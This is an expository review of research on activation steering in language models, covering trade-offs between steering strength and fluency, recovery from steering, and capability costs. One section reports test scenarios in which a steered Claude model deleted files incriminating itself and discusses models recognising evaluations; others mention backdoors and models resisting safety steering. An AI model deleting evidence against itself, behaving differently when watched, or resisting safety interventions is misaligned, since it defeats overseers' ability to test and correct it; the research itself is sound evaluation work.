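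Preference depends on both the push towards the concept and the loss of validity. With m₀, β and b at zero, α and p at 1, and L at 16, preference rises from 0.94 at strength 1 to a peak of 2 at strength 4, then falls to 1.2 at strength 12. Validity is 0.5 at strength 4 and 0.1 at strength 12. A developer who raised the strength until the target behaviour was most pronounced would therefore have lost half of the validity.

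Xu and colleagues measured these curves on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathic traits, prompts about seeking power, and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. As steering strength rose from zero, preference changed nearly linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero, fell on both sides, and eventually levelled off too. Slight steering sometimes raised utility, which they interpret as a sign that the unsteered activation was not exactly on the manifold.

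The fitted curves had an average R² of at least 0.94 for preference and 0.98 for utility, where 1 is a perfect fit. High scores are easier to get here because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the measured curves are smooth. A harder test is to fit the curves on one set of questions and apply them unchanged to another. For steering vectors, the utility curves still fit well on this test, with an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The preference curves fit less well. Most had an R² between 0.65 and 0.99, but one had an R² of −0.14, which is worse than always guessing the average.

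Xu and colleagues never calculated how far any activation was from the region where ordinary ones lie. They inferred validity from the same behaviour that it is meant to explain. Another mechanism could produce similar curves. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer's main computations, so adding a large vector can greatly shrink the original activation's share of the result. If m·v is ten times as long as h, h makes up only about a tenth of what the next layer receives. As m grows, the output would depend less and less on the prompt, and both curves would level off, whether or not ordinary activations occupy a thin region. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are a further reason for caution, since the interventions that used them could not be identified by their distance from natural activations.

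### Weight edits show the same trade-off

Xu and colleagues made the same measurements on two methods that edit the weights. Local weight fine-tuning retrains a matrix in one layer, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two small trained matrices to an existing one. A weight edit ΔW, scaled by m, changes the layer's output by m·ΔW·h, which depends on the input h, whereas steering always adds m·v. Preference and utility still followed similarly shaped curves for all three methods.

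The trade-off is therefore not limited to inference-time interventions, and switching from steering to fine-tuning doesn't automatically avoid it. But the curves come from multiplying a finished edit by a range of strengths, while developers normally use fine-tuned weights without rescaling them. The curves therefore don't show that ordinary fine-tuning reduces utility as much as strong steering does. The weight edits were also less predictable on new questions, with an R² as low as −12.03 for one preference curve, although that test had only eight questions per concept.

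Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, for steering vectors and weight edits alike. It minimises

λ₁·L₊ + λ₂·L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

where L₊ = −ln P₊ and L₋ = −ln P₋, and the other letters are settings. Keeping L₊ and L₋ small keeps both prewritten answers probable, which protects utility. The difference L₋ − L₊ is the preference log-odds, so the last term pushes preference up only until it reaches the margin θ.

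Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score the outputs from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, then combined the three scores. SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 on both Gemma and Qwen. Vectors trained with an earlier objective, RePS, scored 1.56 on Gemma and 1.64 on Qwen, while plain differences of means scored 1.06 and 1.00. SPLIT's advantage over other trained methods was less consistent. Across vectors and weight edits, it had the best combined score in four of six comparisons. Most of the gain over differences of means seems to come from training the vector, not from SPLIT's particular objective. The study left safety-critical content largely unexplored, so it's unclear how well these results would carry over to refusals.

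### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow and colleagues explain the straight part of the preference curve without a manifold. They treat the model's answers as the result of weighing two hypotheses, for instance that the speaker has a certain personality or doesn't. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, while steering changes how probable the hypothesis was before any evidence. On the log-odds scale the two effects add up:

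log-odds of the concept = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting belief. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α (a different constant from the one above) makes each further example count for less. The steering term follows from assuming that the model represents the concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept's probability is a logistic function of the activation's component along that direction. Adding m times the direction then shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt.

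Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because 1.5 × √16 = 6. It needs about 7 examples at steering strength 1 and about 2 at strength 2. Bigelow and colleagues' fitted formula predicted this tipping point well, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also worked on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

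If this account is right, moderate steering affects a model's answers in much the same way as a persuasive prompt, which the model can handle. But the account holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the range was −3 to 3 for three of the personality traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for two others. At larger strengths, the yes-or-no answers drifted towards chance, even when the prompt contained enough examples to determine the answer. A stronger prior belief should make answers more certain, so a change of belief can't explain this drift. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that very strong steering pushes activations out of the region where the formula applies. Xu and colleagues hold a similar view.

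Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples can't be equivalent inside the model, since no prompt produces the steered activations. They put up to 64 examples before a prompt in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. But any long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to the concept. More importantly, Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts the model's answers, and very different activations can lead to the same answer.

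*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) shows that many different activations can produce the same logits. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. The activations that give a fixed set of logits for the four possible answers to one multiple-choice question generally form a set with 3,580 dimensions. Even a single added vector that has to give chosen logits on 40 questions at once can still vary in 3,424 dimensions.

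The researchers made three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters hide their knowledge of school science in two ways, by a prompt and by fine-tuning. They calculated a steering direction from 40 correct answers, without observing the models answer honestly. Steering raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models. The steering direction was nearly at right angles to the one that separates honest activations from the others, and it worked in two cases where the honest direction failed.

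A vector of 3,584 numbers could hardly contain the answers to unseen questions, so the knowledge must have come from the model. Steering in an unnatural direction can therefore leave useful abilities intact, at least for choosing among four letters. It can also produce the right behaviour without reproducing the internal state that normally leads to it.

### What a steered safety test can establish

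That matters for testers who steer a model to stop it from recognising a test. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that the later Sonnet 5 mentions being tested more often than earlier models do, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

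Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the experiment behind the 8% misalignment rate that Mishra and colleagues cite. It used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and over 80% of its responses included a suspicion that the scenario was a test. Researchers then steered it away from 14 directions that they associated with testing, fiction or simulation. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

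Steering against any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. For most, the misconduct rate stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The 8% figure is therefore close to the maximum over 14 attempts, not a typical result. It is also imprecise, since 8 cases in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

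Damage from steering could have caused the misconduct, so Anthropic also steered along ten random autoencoder directions of the same length as the chosen ones. The model never misbehaved under these, which is good evidence that disturbance alone isn't enough to cause misconduct. But the control is incomplete because the random directions did not match the varying lengths of the four prompt-difference vectors, and Grant and colleagues' work on harmless and pernicious shifts shows that vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently.

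In the published example of misconduct in these scenarios, the model was steered with one of the prompt-difference vectors. It carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files, without the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. They excluded garbled transcripts, but that filter wouldn't catch fluent text with poor judgement. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, and they call for more systematic ways to set it and to measure degradation.

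The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misconduct rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that similar steering of that model increased cooperation with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

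Misconduct under steering shows that the model's weights can produce it, but not how often it would happen in real use, where nobody adds a vector. Testers would do best to treat it as a lead and look for a realistic prompt that produces the same behaviour. Finding no misconduct is also inconclusive, because the vector may have missed whatever the model uses to recognise tests, or suppressed only its remarks about them. Testers could make either result more informative by checking the model's reasoning on unrelated tasks at the same steering strength. They could also try the method on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua describes training models to act differently under evaluation, which would make this second check possible.

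Anthropic also steered the model during longer simulated conversations with an automated auditor. Some vectors increased misconduct more than random vectors did, mostly in the form of compliance with harmful instructions. Anthropic had to use weaker steering in these conversations than in the single-response scenarios to keep the model from degrading.

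## Does a steered model recover, or does the disturbance grow as it writes?

Anthropic's researchers had to steer Claude more weakly in long conversations than in single answers, which suggests that damage from steering can build up as a model writes. But a model may also recover, in two ways. The layers after the steered one may push the altered activation back towards ordinary values before the model picks its next word. The model also reads what it has already written, and may return to the question after straying from it. The first kind of recovery doesn't guarantee the second, because an activation can come to look ordinary and still lead to fluent text on the wrong subject.

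### Recovery from layer to layer

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, proposed that a model's layers funnel activations into regions that produce coherent text, which they call basins. To find these regions, they moved an activation x around a circle and recorded what the next layers did with each point. For a direction u of length 1 at right angles to x, the circle is

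γ(θ) = |x|·(x̂·cos θ + u·sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0 the point is the original activation, and at 180° it is the exact opposite. Every point is as long as x, so only the direction varies.

They measured two properties of the output, norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the activation's length after the layers divided by its length before. Speed is how quickly the output moves as θ changes. Where speed is low, the layers map neighbouring activations closer together than elsewhere on the circle, so a small disturbance there has less effect on the output.

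In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, norm growth was modest around activations from real text and much higher further round the circle. The researchers also tested random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These landed in the region of modest growth too, but at many layers they shrank, while real activations usually grew. At the best layer of each model, a simple threshold on norm growth separated real activations from random vectors almost perfectly, with scores between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. At some of the last layers, it did little better than chance.

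A distance measure based only on mean and covariance would score these random vectors as normal, even though the layers process them differently. This may be one reason distance identified the planted pathways so poorly in Liu and Chen's tests.

As the random vectors passed through more layers, their norm growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. The evidence is indirect because an activation can grow at a normal rate without carrying the right information. In many of these tests, they removed the preceding text to isolate the parts of each layer that process a token on its own, but the norm-growth curves looked similar with the text left in.

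When the circle passed through two real activations, speed peaked between them. Finlayson and colleagues call this peak a velocity barrier. The layers stretch the space there, which pushes the two activations apart and keeps each in its own basin. Pairs of random vectors generally had no such barrier. If this is right, the layers can correct a push that stops short of the barrier. A push that crosses it moves the activation into another basin, where the same correction keeps it, and the text stays coherent while the effect of the steering persists.

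In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal seems to persist after steering stops. Along the usual refusal direction, the activations from an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one basin, and those from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in another. When the researchers steered only the first token of the answer about the sky into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the later tokens tended to fall in that basin too. This illustration uses only one harmless and one harmful request, and it doesn't establish what kept the later tokens there. An answer that opens like a refusal usually continues as one, so the words already written might have been enough to keep the model refusing.

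Finlayson and colleagues also used basins to choose the steering strength when steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they set the strength so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on Wikipedia. On other web text, the per-token strength reduced the share of cases in which the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token from 8.18% to 6.61%, and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.81% to 77.94%. The gains on Wikipedia were smaller.

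Picking the best strength for each token in hindsight would have cut the non-Chinese share to 3.92%, so using the basins achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. The test looked at only one next token at a time, so it did not measure whether longer passages stay coherent.

Layers can probably correct a disturbance only up to a limit. The circles keep an activation's length fixed, whereas ordinary steering can make it much longer. When the researchers tried straight lines instead, the layers of some models added nearly the same vector to every activation far enough out. A correction of fixed size can't undo a disturbance that keeps growing with the steering strength.

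### Recovery in the text

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for recovery visible in the text. They asked five models of 2 to 70 billion parameters to explain everyday tasks, such as organising a closet, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders and aimed to set each vector's strength so that the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the attempts and counted a new one only if the model explicitly started over, for instance with "Wait, that's not right".

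Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all the answers, it did so and its last attempt scored higher than its first, even though the steering continued. The other four models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, started over and improved in fewer than 1% of answers. In one example, the 70B model was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave an explanation that scored 75 but still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

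No model started over in any of the 7,892 answers written without steering, so the steering caused the restarts. Steering vectors made without a sparse autoencoder, from the activations of random Wikipedia titles, produced successful restarts too, in 3.6% of 278 answers.

The 3.8% depends on the set-up, however. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the chosen level, and stronger steering made the output repetitive. The researchers also chose the 70B model's steering layer partly because recovery was easier to see there. But the count leaves out answers that drifted back to the question without an explicit restart. The researchers tried a second scoring method to catch such cases but didn't use it for their results, because it gave high scores to many answers in which a human rater saw little recovery.

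McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model has to detect the steering itself in order to start over. They gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the opening of an off-topic answer written under steering and let it continue. It started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text it received, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted on only 2–3% of the same prompts, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

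The researchers then asked why a model stays on topic after restarting. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful text before them, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement, and that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may account for the rest. But they took the corrections from answers in which the model had recovered, which probably raised the 54.5 score.

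An experiment on the model's internals gives some evidence that restarts depend partly on features that track whether an answer fits its question. The researchers compared activations on questions paired with their own answers and with the wrong answers, and found 26 autoencoder features that differed. Setting these features to zero cut the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features that were active equally often and equally strongly didn't reduce either rate.

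On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features lowered successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only three answers, from 12 to 9. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and some were less active, so the features are not a simple detector of off-topic text.

### Would a model resist safety steering?

This resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could equally undo a steering vector that a developer added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish harmful interventions from beneficial ones.

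The researchers didn't test safety vectors, and models may resist these less. They excluded features with abstract labels, such as one about diplomatically rejecting a request, because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. A refusal caused by steering is on topic and reads like something the model might normally write, so the model has much less reason to start over than when a paragraph on body positions appears in an answer about probability. The refusal basins also suggest weaker resistance, since a single push was enough to change the whole answer.

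The prompt also affects how often a model recovers. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 31.7% of answers, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer could use such an instruction as a simple defence. A user might also try a similar one against a safety vector, but the researchers didn't test this.

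Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction worked less well. The model started over more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The training examples didn't include active steering, so the model learned to write corrections without practising them while being steered.

### How steering could accumulate

As a transformer generates text, it stores two vectors for each token at every layer, the key and the value, in a key-value cache that it uses when processing later tokens. Steering a token at one layer changes the keys and values that the layers above compute for it. A later token then receives its own steering vector and, through the cache, some of the effect of the vectors added to earlier tokens.

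Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that small changes can compound in this way, through the layers and from token to token, until the model is "oversteered". Their alternative, cache steering, changes the cache only once. After the model has read the prompt, a program adds steering vectors to the stored keys and values of one token at every layer:

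K* = K + c₁·Sₖ and V* = V + c₂·Sᵥ

Here K and V are the stored key and value, Sₖ and Sᵥ are the steering vectors for each, and c₁ and c₂ set the strength. The model doesn't recompute the stored keys and values, so a change at one layer doesn't affect the change at the next. It still uses the altered entries when generating later tokens, so the steering affects the whole answer.

Accumulation needn't mean unlimited growth. Suppose steering adds a disturbance of size s to every token, and each token also picks up a share r of the average disturbance in the tokens before it. If the average settles at a value a, then a = s + r·a, which gives

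a = s / (1 − r)

If steering adds a disturbance s at each token, and each token passes on r times its total disturbance to the next, then with r = 0.5 the disturbance levels off at 2s. It grows without limit only if r is 1 or more. If a program steers only a fraction q of the tokens, the average disturbance levels off at q·s / (1 − r), so steering 4% of tokens produces 4% of the build-up that steering every token would. Real attention isn't this simple, but the calculation separates how much disturbance enters from how much each token passes on, which the argument about accumulation doesn't distinguish.

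Belitsky and colleagues used steering to make models reason step by step, and measured the final accuracy of six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They didn't measure whether the disturbance grew as the models wrote. Cache steering beat standard steering in 19 of 24 comparisons when the models always took their most probable token. Models with standard steering usually scored close to unsteered ones, so the disturbance doesn't seem to have grown out of control.

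The accuracy figures could understate the damage, though. When a program couldn't find an answer in the model's response to a multiple-choice question, it forced the model to pick an option, even if the response made no sense. The researchers report that this was especially common with standard steering. They discarded results where the forced answers raised accuracy significantly.

### Twenty turns of conversation

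In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured change over a long text. They steered every token that Qwen3-8B generated in conversations of 20 replies, each up to 300 tokens long, and kept the altered cache from one reply to the next. They wanted the model to bring in a concept, such as islands and geographical locations. Another model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The researchers ran 30 conversations for each method, across five concepts.

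With standard difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and expressed the target concept fell from 36% in the first three turns to 10% in the last three. The share expressing the concept barely changed, from 51% to 50%, but the share that were fluent fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck repeating itself. Without steering, every reply was fluent, so the length of the conversation alone didn't cause the decline.

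Xenos and colleagues also tested their own way of building the vector. They took the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts, then kept only the part in directions where activations vary more for the target than for the other concepts. This should remove accidental features of the examples, such as topic or style. With this vector, the combined share fell from 93% to 80%. Nearly all replies stayed on concept, but fluency dropped from 98% to 83%.

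The figure for an instruction in the system prompt fell from 91% to 71%. The replies stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often. Steering is applied again at every token, while the instruction appears only at the start and gets further from the new text as the conversation goes on. In a long conversation, a developer risks less fluent replies with steering and weaker control with an instruction.

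The two steering methods used the same code to add their vectors at the same layer and at every token. The vectors differed, and their strengths may have too, because the researchers tuned each method separately on the first reply. Standard steering had already made about a third of replies in the first three turns disfluent, so it may have started close to the point where Qwen3-8B breaks down.

The experiment also doesn't show how the damage spread. It could have spread through the altered cache or through the text itself, since a model tends to repeat itself more once its earlier output contains repetition. Rerunning the conversations with the same text but a clean cache would distinguish these two explanations.

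### Steering only at paragraph breaks

Vitenko (2026) ran this kind of replay on VERS, a method that steers far less often and is meant to shorten the reasoning of models that keep rechecking their work. VERS adds a fixed vector only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of tokens. In Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector has the same norm as the activation it changes, so each intervention is large.

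In a test of an early version of the method on 120 mathematics questions, the effect neither faded nor spread as the answers went on. Without steering, 41.8% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt such as "Wait", as did 46.8% of the 31st to 50th. With steering, the figures were 0.4% and 0.0%. Repetition didn't rise later in the answers, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. Adding random vectors of the same size in the same places left the share of paragraphs that opened with doubt close to normal. The results for later paragraphs include only answers that ran that long, so they exclude any that broke down and stopped early.

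For the replay, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers, containing 1.93 million tokens, through the model twice, with and without the steering. The text was identical both times, so any difference away from the paragraph breaks had to come through the cache. Right after a steered break, the typical token was hundreds of times more probable with steering than without. Elsewhere, the probability of 99.1% of tokens changed by no more than about a fifth, and only 30 tokens in 1.9 million became more than ten times as probable.

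The replay is the most direct evidence on whether the disturbance accumulates in the cache, and it showed almost no buildup. It holds the text fixed, so it doesn't measure changes that spread through the text.

However, steering infrequently does not guarantee safety. When the vector was reversed to encourage doubt, 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers reached the length limit, compared with 0.75% normally. The schedule may have contributed, because each extra paragraph of doubt ends in another break, where the program steers towards doubt again. The normal vector leads to fewer paragraphs and therefore fewer interventions.

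Stronger steering also caused failures in the largest model tested, Qwen3-235B-A22B. At twice the strength used on the small model, it hit the length limit in 39% of its attempts at hard competition problems. On the same problems, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts even at its normal strength, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 43%.

### Does frequency explain the disagreement?

| Method | Where it acts | How often | Length tested | Change along the text |
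|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache steering | Keys and values at all layers | Once, on one prompt token | Averages of 225 to 329 tokens per model | Not measured |
| Difference of means | Layer 21 of Qwen3-8B | Every generated token | 20 replies of up to 300 tokens | Fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% |
| Covariance method | Layer 21 of Qwen3-8B | Every generated token | 20 replies of up to 300 tokens | Fluent replies fell from 98% to 83% |
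| VERS (early version) | Layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B | 3–5% of tokens | Up to 6,144 tokens | No rise in repetition |

How often each method steers may explain these results. Both methods that steered every token lost fluency, and the one that steered about one twenty-fifth as often showed no build-up of the disturbance. Vitenko offers this explanation and cites earlier work by Kang and colleagues, in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

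But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Xenos and colleagues kept it constant, and fluency still fell by 52 percentage points with one vector and 15 with another. Vitenko also kept the schedule constant, and reversing the vector broke the model. The vector's direction matters in both cases, and its strength probably does too.

Another experiment by Xenos and colleagues suggests one reason why. They took about 90% of their examples from a single group of topics, so that a simple difference of averages would pick up the topic along with the concept. The unfiltered vector's score fell by 46%, while the filtered vector's fell by 12%. If unwanted features also accumulate over a conversation, a cleaner vector should keep working for longer, although this experiment tested only single replies.

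The studies also differ in model, task and what they counted as damage, so comparing them can't show the effect of steering frequency alone. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would use one vector and one model, vary the share of tokens steered, and adjust the strength so that the target behaviour stayed equally common. For safety steering, it would be especially useful to know how long a refusal lasts after steering only the first token, and whether the disturbance builds up less with methods that act only when needed, such as activation capping.

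Robotics offers a case where frequent steering helped over a long run. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, changed a robot model's activations at every step of computing an action. From successful and failed runs, they built a matrix C that keeps directions prominent in the successes but not in the failures, and shrinks the rest. The new activation is

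h' = h·Mᵀ, with M = (1 − β)·I + β·C

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, and β sets the strength between 0 and 1. C scales every direction by a factor between 0 and 1, so the method can shorten an activation but never lengthen it. Adding a vector has no such limit.

On ten long kitchen tasks in simulation, the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 43% of runs without steering, 47% with an added vector and 80% with COAST. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the tasks. They argue that small early deviations compound, and that COAST prevents this by suppressing directions linked to failure. They used an early training checkpoint that still failed often, because the method needs examples of failure. A fully trained robot would have less room to improve.

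They also tracked the activations over time. Steered runs that succeeded stayed close to the average path of unsteered successes. Steered runs that failed either moved part of the way towards that path or returned to the usual path of failures. This comparison is partly circular, since successful runs may resemble one another with or without steering. The higher success rate is better evidence that steering changed the course of the runs, but it doesn't show whether steering prevented early errors or helped the robot recover from them.

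## How much fluency, capability and predictability does steering cost?

The experiments on long texts mostly used one steering strength for each vector. To find out how steering strength affects the model's performance, researchers have to test it at several strengths. How much performance drops depends a good deal on the test.

### From no effect to collapse

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, ran such sweeps on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the models to continue toxic prompts without toxicity, and to continue neutral openings in a fearful or sad way. Each steering vector combined the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between examples of the target and a contrasting set. The researchers scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at every token in one intermediate layer. They used classifiers to score toxicity and emotion, and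 measured fluency by the output's perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2, and by the share of three- and four-token sequences that recurred.

As steering strength increased, the effect on toxicity or emotion grew and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at low strengths, then rose steeply along with repetition. Past that point, extra steering gained little and badly damaged the text, much as in the preference and utility curves of Xu and colleagues. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore chose strengths just below that point. For toxicity, fear and sadness, these were 2, 2.5 and 2 in Llama, and 35, 30 and 35 in Gemma.

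Gemma did not tolerate 15 times more steering than Llama in any useful sense, because activations differ in length between models and layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, makes strengths comparable by dividing the length of the added vector by r, the average length of unsteered activations at that layer:

relative strength = |m|·|v| / r

Adding a vector of length 35 to activations with an average length of 140 in one model gives the same relative strength, 0.25, as adding a vector of length 2 to activations with an average length of 8 in another. A reported strength is therefore hard to interpret without the model, the layer and the length of the vector.

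The sweeps probably understate the damage from plain steering, since Eshraghi and colleagues used three safeguards by default. They rescaled each steered activation to its original length, capped its component along the steering vector, and lowered the scores of words already used. On a sample of Gemma's toxicity task, the safeguards together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. Lowering the scores of used words reduces repetition directly, so the drop in repetition doesn't show that the activations were closer to normal. The outputs were also at most 128 tokens long, too short to show the kind of decline that Xenos and colleagues saw over twenty replies.

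Steering fewer tokens also reduces the total amount of steering, but how much of the effect remains depends on the behaviour. Steering about half of Gemma's tokens at random reduced the toxicity score by 0.237, close to the 0.263 from steering 87% of them. For fear, the gain was 0.108 with about half the tokens and 0.251 with 87%. Perplexity and repetition on the toxicity task rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. The best steering strength per token was higher when fewer tokens were steered.

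Steered text can score high for the target behaviour and still be poorly written, even at the chosen steering strengths. The emotion classifier gave a fear score of 0.98 to a steered story about a night walk that ends "But I don still coming back into the forest every day."

### The price of a safety gain

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, measured the safety of OLMo 3 7B with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and its general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They steered the model with a difference-of-means vector at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

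Steering every token at higher strengths brought limited further safety and substantially reduced ability. Steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, kept safety at a comparable level and preserved more ability. Longer steering added a little safety but reduced ability more. In one example, steering a single token made the model answer a request for drug-synthesis steps with "Sorry" and continue with a full refusal.

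To compare durations, Zhu and Zhu picked the strength that gave the most safety while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered MMLU-Pro score. That rule allows a model to lose up to a fifth of its score, which many developers would find unacceptable. They also tested strengths in tenfold steps, so a better setting might lie between them.

Duration and strength can partly replace each other. Suppose a program adds a vector with strength λ at several tokens, and a later token gives the i-th of these an attention weight of aᵢ. Zhu and Zhu show that steering token j alone has roughly the same effect on that attention computation if its strength is

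β = λ·(Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ

With 128 steered tokens, a strength of 0.1 and equal weights, β is 12.8. If token j gets ten times the weight of each other token, β falls to 0.1 × 137 / 10, or 1.37. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength came closer to reproducing the attention output of full steering than any other single-token strength tested. The formula wasn't used to choose strengths for the safety tests, however, because a perfect imitation of full steering might also reproduce its loss of ability.

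Raj first set limits on the loss of ability, then looked for the strongest steering within them. Raj tested the chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters each) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model was steered towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The steering vectors were again differences of means, applied at the layer where steering moved the behaviour most. Their strengths ranged from −2 to 2 times the average length of such vectors at that layer. The layer was usually about a third to a half of the way through the network, but about two thirds in Qwen.

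Three multiple-choice tests measured ability: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for school science and HellaSwag for common sense. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three tests. Raj then kept these settings fixed and checked them on new questions.

With a limit of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering. Steering still changed the behaviour on new questions in 23 of the other 24, but only 9 of the 24 stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 55 combinations allowed some steering, and 40 passed both checks. Raising the limit to five points increased this only to 43 of 56. The gains were moderate, with steering raising the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 across all the chosen settings.

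The poor result at the one-point margin may be partly due to the size of the tests. Suppose steering makes 4% of 1,500 answers newly wrong and another 4% newly right. Accuracy is unchanged, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.08/1500), or about 0.7 percentage points. The lower end of the confidence interval is therefore more than a point below zero, and the setting fails. Raj acknowledges this sensitivity. A developer who wants to guarantee a loss below one point needs much larger tests, whatever the true damage is.

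Raj also chose the layer without considering the model's capability. Steering at another layer might have had a slightly weaker effect but reduced capability much less, so these figures don't establish the best trade-off that steering can reach.

### When the test misses the damage

Settings that passed the three-point limit did worse on tests that were not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and more at higher relative strengths. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 conditions, so the average drop is much more certain than the drop for any one vector.

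A multiple-choice test can miss damage from steering because it requires only one decision and compares only the scores of the given answers. If steering moved most of the probability to nonsense but left the order of the options unchanged, the test result would be the same. A written solution needs hundreds of acceptable tokens in a row. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 200-token solution fails about 18% of the time for that reason alone, compared with 0.1% for a one-token answer.

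Raj's measure of behaviour also covers only the two prepared answers. In the earlier example where steering left those answers with probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001, this measure would be 0.9, although the model would almost always write something else.

Perplexity on human text can also miss damage. In an experiment by Arora and colleagues, it barely reflected the errors that accumulated in the model's own writing.

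In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported similar trouble with multiple-choice tests. They tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which people have altered to remove refusal and then uploaded for others to use. Someone could add a backdoor at the same time, and users could not easily notice it.

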